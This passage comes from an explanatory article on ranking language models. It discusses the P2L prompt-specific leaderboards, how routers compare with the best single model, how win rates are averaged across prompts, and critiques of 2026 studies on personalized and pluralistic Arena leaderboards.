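On IFEval, 88% of the models share the top score on a typical prompt, so there is almost nothing to gain by choosing between them, and a router that picks a different model from the best one will mostly add mistakes. On GPQA, the oracle's score overstates what a router could gain. It is nearly 100%, about 19 points above the best single model, but with 66 models answering multiple-choice questions, at least one will usually be right by chance. Only 1% of GPQA's questions have a single best model.

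The router did better only on Omni-MATH, by about 1.4 percentage points, and that gain was no longer statistically significant after Lu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

These results don't transfer directly to P2L, which wasn't part of the study. The study's routers learned from about half of each question set, at most 500 prompts, whereas P2L learned from up to 1.5 million votes. Votes also leave more room for routing than right-or-wrong scores. If all the models solve a problem correctly, they tie on a benchmark, but a voter may still prefer the clearer explanation. This may be why P2L's routers beat the best single model on Arena but only matched it on LiveBench.

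Lu and colleagues also tried a router that can fall back on the best single model when its predictions are uncertain. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, it made smaller errors than a router that always had to choose, but it made larger ones on Omni-MATH. P2L's router would need a measure of its own uncertainty to fall back in this way.

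## Can P2L rank models for one user, and is one global ranking still meaningful?

A company that wants one model for all its work needs a ranking for a whole set of prompts. To produce this aggregated leaderboard, P2L predicts a leaderboard for each prompt in the set and converts it into win rates for every pair of models. It then averages each pair's win rates over the prompts and fits one Bradley-Terry model to the averages as if they were votes. For example, an average of 57% counts as 57 wins and 43 losses in 100 contests.

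### Why P2L averages win rates

Averaging the coefficients would be simpler, but it can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's coefficient is 2 higher than B's on math prompts and 1 lower on writing prompts. A then wins 88% of the math contests and 27% of the writing ones. The table shows the effect of changing the share of math prompts.

| Share of math prompts | A's average lead in coefficients | Win rate that lead implies | A's actual win rate |
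|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.40 | 40% | 39% |
| 35% | +0.05 | 51% | 48% |
| 50% | +0.50 | 62% | 57% |
| 80% | +1.40 | 80% | 76% |

With 35% math prompts, averaging the coefficients ranks A first, although A would lose more contests than it won. This error occurs because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, the win rate rises more slowly as a lead grows. Raising a lead from 0 to 2 lifts the win rate from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 2 to 4 lifts it only to 98%. Both changes add the same amount to the average coefficient, so it gives too much weight to prompts where one model is already far ahead.

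For two models, the final fit reproduces the average win rate exactly. If half the prompts are about math, A leads by 52 Arena points, whereas averaging the coefficients would give it a lead of 87. With three or more models, usually no set of scores matches all the average win rates, so the fit only approximates them.

Ranking models by how often they win ignores how much better the winning answer is. With 35% math, B wins more often, but A has the larger advantage where it is ahead, so some people might reasonably prefer A. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies rankings based on the average strength of people's preferences. One vote per person on each task generally can't reveal this strength, because a vote records only which answer won. The same person has to compare the same two models on the same task several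 times, so that the share of wins indicates how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows slowly as the models get closer, rising by a roughly fixed amount each time the gap halves.

Arena's votes don't have these repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had fewer than three votes per user across all prompts. Averaging P2L's coefficients wouldn't solve the problem either, because each coefficient reflects how a mixed group of voters would judge a prompt and doesn't show how strong each person's preference is.

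As with the global ranking, the order depends on the mix of prompts. B is ahead until math makes up 38% of the prompts, and A is ahead above that share.

### How well the aggregated leaderboards match real votes

Frick and colleagues tested P2L's aggregated leaderboards on Chinese and math prompts, two categories with enough votes for their own rankings. The leaderboards came close to those rankings after 100 to 250 prompts, whereas a stable ranking normally takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes.

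P2L needs fewer prompts because a vote gives one result for one pair of models, while a prompt-specific leaderboard gives a win rate for every pair. Suppose P2L's forecasts for a pair typically vary by 10 percentage points from prompt to prompt. A hundred prompts would then give the average forecast with a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with about 10 points for a hundred real votes on that pair.

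However, extra prompts reduce only random variation. If P2L overrates a model on every Chinese prompt, the aggregated leaderboard will overrate it too. Chinese and math are large categories, so P2L probably had plenty of relevant votes to learn from. The check is weaker evidence about a narrow subject such as tax law, where a company would need P2L more but have too few votes to test it.

Frick and colleagues also used P2L to compare models by topic. It ranked OpenAI's o1-mini well ahead of GPT-4o on arithmetic and behind it on horror stories. This is plausible, since o1-mini was built for step-by-step reasoning, but it is P2L's prediction, and nobody collected new votes to confirm it.

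Real votes show similar reversals on broader topics. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang used software to sort about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024 into topics. Anthropic's Claude did better than Google's Gemini on programming but worse on creative writing.

The boundaries between topics are partly arbitrary. When Tang and colleagues changed the tool that measures how similar two prompts are, questions about AI moved from programming into their own category. An aggregated leaderboard for a company's own prompts avoids this problem because it doesn't require sorting them into topics.

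### What "personalized" means

Frick and colleagues say that P2L allows "personalized evaluations based on a user's prompt history". P2L has no other information about the user, so two people with the same past prompts get the same ranking, even if one prefers short answers and the other thorough ones.

For each prompt, P2L predicts how Arena's voters in general would judge the answers, so it can adapt a ranking to someone's work but not directly to their taste. Some of a person's taste may show in their prompts, for instance if they often ask for brief answers or write formally. But P2L can't learn from a user's own votes, so someone who always prefers the model that most people dislike will keep getting the majority's ranking.

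How much this matters depends on how much people's tastes differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tried to measure that by ranking models separately for each of 115 Arena users. The users came from an older public dataset of 13,383 people and 20 models, and each had cast at least 25 votes. They wrote an average of 59 different prompts each.

The researchers ranked the AI models from each user's votes, once with the Bradley-Terry model and once with Elo ratings. They then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the global one, leaving out models the user had never voted on. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

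| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the global ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 94% | 70% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 10% | 43% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is "actively misleading" for most users choosing a model. The Bradley-Terry column seems to support this conclusion, because a typical user's preferences there appear almost unrelated to everyone else's.

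But both columns come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why the columns disagree. The researchers suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the global one. The second part doesn't work because each user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes, so any smoothing pulls the ratings towards each other and not towards the global order. The correlation of 0.43 must come from real agreement between the user's votes and other people's.

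A likelier explanation is that Bradley-Terry is unreliable with so few votes. Fifty-nine contests among 20 models give each model about six appearances. If a model wins all its contests, its best-fitting score is infinite, so a few lucky wins can produce an extreme ranking. Elo, by contrast, limits how far one vote can move a score.

Noise must also lower the Elo correlation. After six contests, the margin of error on a model's win rate is about 40 percentage points. If a user's tastes matched the average exactly, and the models' true scores typically lay about 100 Arena points above or below the middle, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would reduce the correlation between this user's ranking and the global one to around 0.55. The actual correlation of 0.43 isn't far below that, so differences in taste may account for only a small part of the disagreement.

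Gârbacea and colleagues' significance tests compare the correlations with zero, so they test whether users agree with the global ranking at all, but not whether users disagree with it more than chance would predict. One could test that by splitting each user's votes in half and making a ranking from each half. If a user's two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the global one, there is no evidence of a distinctive taste. One could also simulate users who all share the global preferences.

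The study also includes an experiment closer to what P2L would need for real personalization. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a user's scores for the models from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. Its average error was lower than that of a forecast giving every user the same scores, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. This suggests that prompts contain some information about individual preferences. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the network's design by its performance on those same users, so the gains are probably overestimates.

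### Is the global ranking misleading?

Frick and colleagues regard the global ranking as coarse, but meaningful enough that they judged their own router by its Arena score.

Some results from Avelar Menendez and colleagues show that a single leaderboard is still useful, although they call it "an inadequate summary". They ranked ten models in ten categories. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five in every category, while Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never ranked higher than seventh. The intervals around these ranks are wide, but someone who knew nothing about their future prompts would still do better to choose from the first pair than from the second.

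*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view. It analyzes about 89,000 Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. By its count, 72% of these votes cancel out, because each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The paper attributes this largely to groups of users with conflicting preferences, especially speakers of different languages.

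Votes can cancel out without any such conflict. If A beats B in 64 of 100 contests, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of the votes cancel. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this win rate for a lead of 100 Arena points. A 64% win rate could mean that 64% of people always prefer A, or that everyone prefers A's answer 64% of the time because the quality of answers varies. In both cases, 72% of the votes cancel. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate disagreement between users from inconsistency within each user, because the dataset doesn't identify voters.

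They also argue that the top 50 models are practically indistinguishable, because only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena's site in May 2026. They convert that gap to a 53% win rate, but the correct figure is 57%, since Arena's scale uses powers of 10 and their conversion uses powers of e. That is still a small advantage for so many places, and a reader is right not to care much about a difference of five ranks. But the advantage is detectable, since around 190 votes on a pair are enough to tell 57% from 50%.

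They fitted separate rankings to 388 groups of votes, defined by language, language family, task or a combination. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. Their other main result is that five rankings together covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

This comparison is much less impressive than it looks. A vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings fits it, even if nobody could have known in advance which one to use. Any ranking with large gaps between the models, paired with its reverse, would cover every possible vote, because one of the two always favors the winner. Five random rankings with large gaps would cover about 97% of votes, since each would have an even chance of favoring the winner and all five would fail only one time in 32.

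The groups' rankings tend to have large gaps, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as a sign of agreement within each group, but small samples also produce large gaps. The researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, and scored each group's ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. For the 65% threshold, one of their methods picked the rankings for Thai prompts, creativity prompts in Dutch, math in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. These five groups seem unlikely to represent the main kinds of taste among Arena's users.

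Moondra and colleagues found smaller gaps in random groups of votes than in language groups. This would be evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups. But some language groups also lack key comparisons. Among the votes on creative writing in Italian, for example, Llama 4 beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an Amazon model, but no votes connected the two pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranked all four models.

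A fairer test would fit the rankings to some of the votes, then check whether the ranking for each remaining vote's language and task predicts the winner better than the global ranking does. P2L has passed a similar test by predicting held-out votes better than the global ranking did. Because P2L takes the prompt as input, its predictions can also reflect the prompt's language. This gives good reason to think that the global ranking hides real differences between prompts, but Moondra and colleagues' figures don't show how large those differences are.

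### A single ranking that represents minorities

The global ranking can also fail people in a way that win rates don't reveal. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary groups of users choosing among six models, a to f. In the first group, 60% of people rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second group, rankings vary much more, and f is everyone's fourth choice.

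The vote between any two models splits the same way in both groups, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same ranking, from a down to f. If people try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in the second group finds their favorite among a, b and c. But 40% of the first group find only the three models they like least. Putting f in the top three would give that 40% their favorite, and the other 60% would still have theirs.

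Haghtalab and colleagues prevent such results with local stability, a rule from the theory of elections. It requires that, for any k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the first group, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, which is over the 33% limit.

To come close to meeting this rule, their method first picks models that suit a large share of users. It then sets those users aside and picks models for the users who are still dissatisfied, repeating until the ranking is complete.

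The researchers tested the idea on simulated users and 20 leading models. They took the Bradley-Terry rankings for 20 categories of Arena prompts and gave each simulated user a ranking similar to one of these. When users' rankings were very close to their category's, the ordinary global ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five models. With more variation it broke the rule only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it didn't break it at all. The two new methods met the rule in every case.

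This counts only mildly against the global ranking, which met the rule at most of the cutoffs even in a simulation built around differences between categories. The evidence that the new methods work is also more experimental than mathematical. The proven limit for a full ranking is at best about 64/k, which exceeds 100% of users, and so guarantees nothing, for any list shorter than 64 models.

Haghtalab and colleagues contrast their approach with P2L, which makes separate rankings for different prompts. They want one ranking that represents every large group of users, including groups that nobody has identified. The difference matters when people disagree about the same prompts. If the 60% and the 40% in the example asked the same questions, P2L would put model a first every time, just as the global ranking does. But if they disagreed because one side wrote code and the other wrote stories,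 P2L could rank each side's favorite first, which is better than making people try three models to find it.

P2L is also more practical because it can use the votes Arena already has. The new methods need a site that chooses each pair of models based on the user's earlier votes, and the number of comparisons each person must make grows roughly in proportion to k. They also assume that a user who prefers one model to another will do so every time, whatever the prompt, unless people with different tasks count as different users. Haghtalab and colleagues leave preferences that vary with the prompt to future work.
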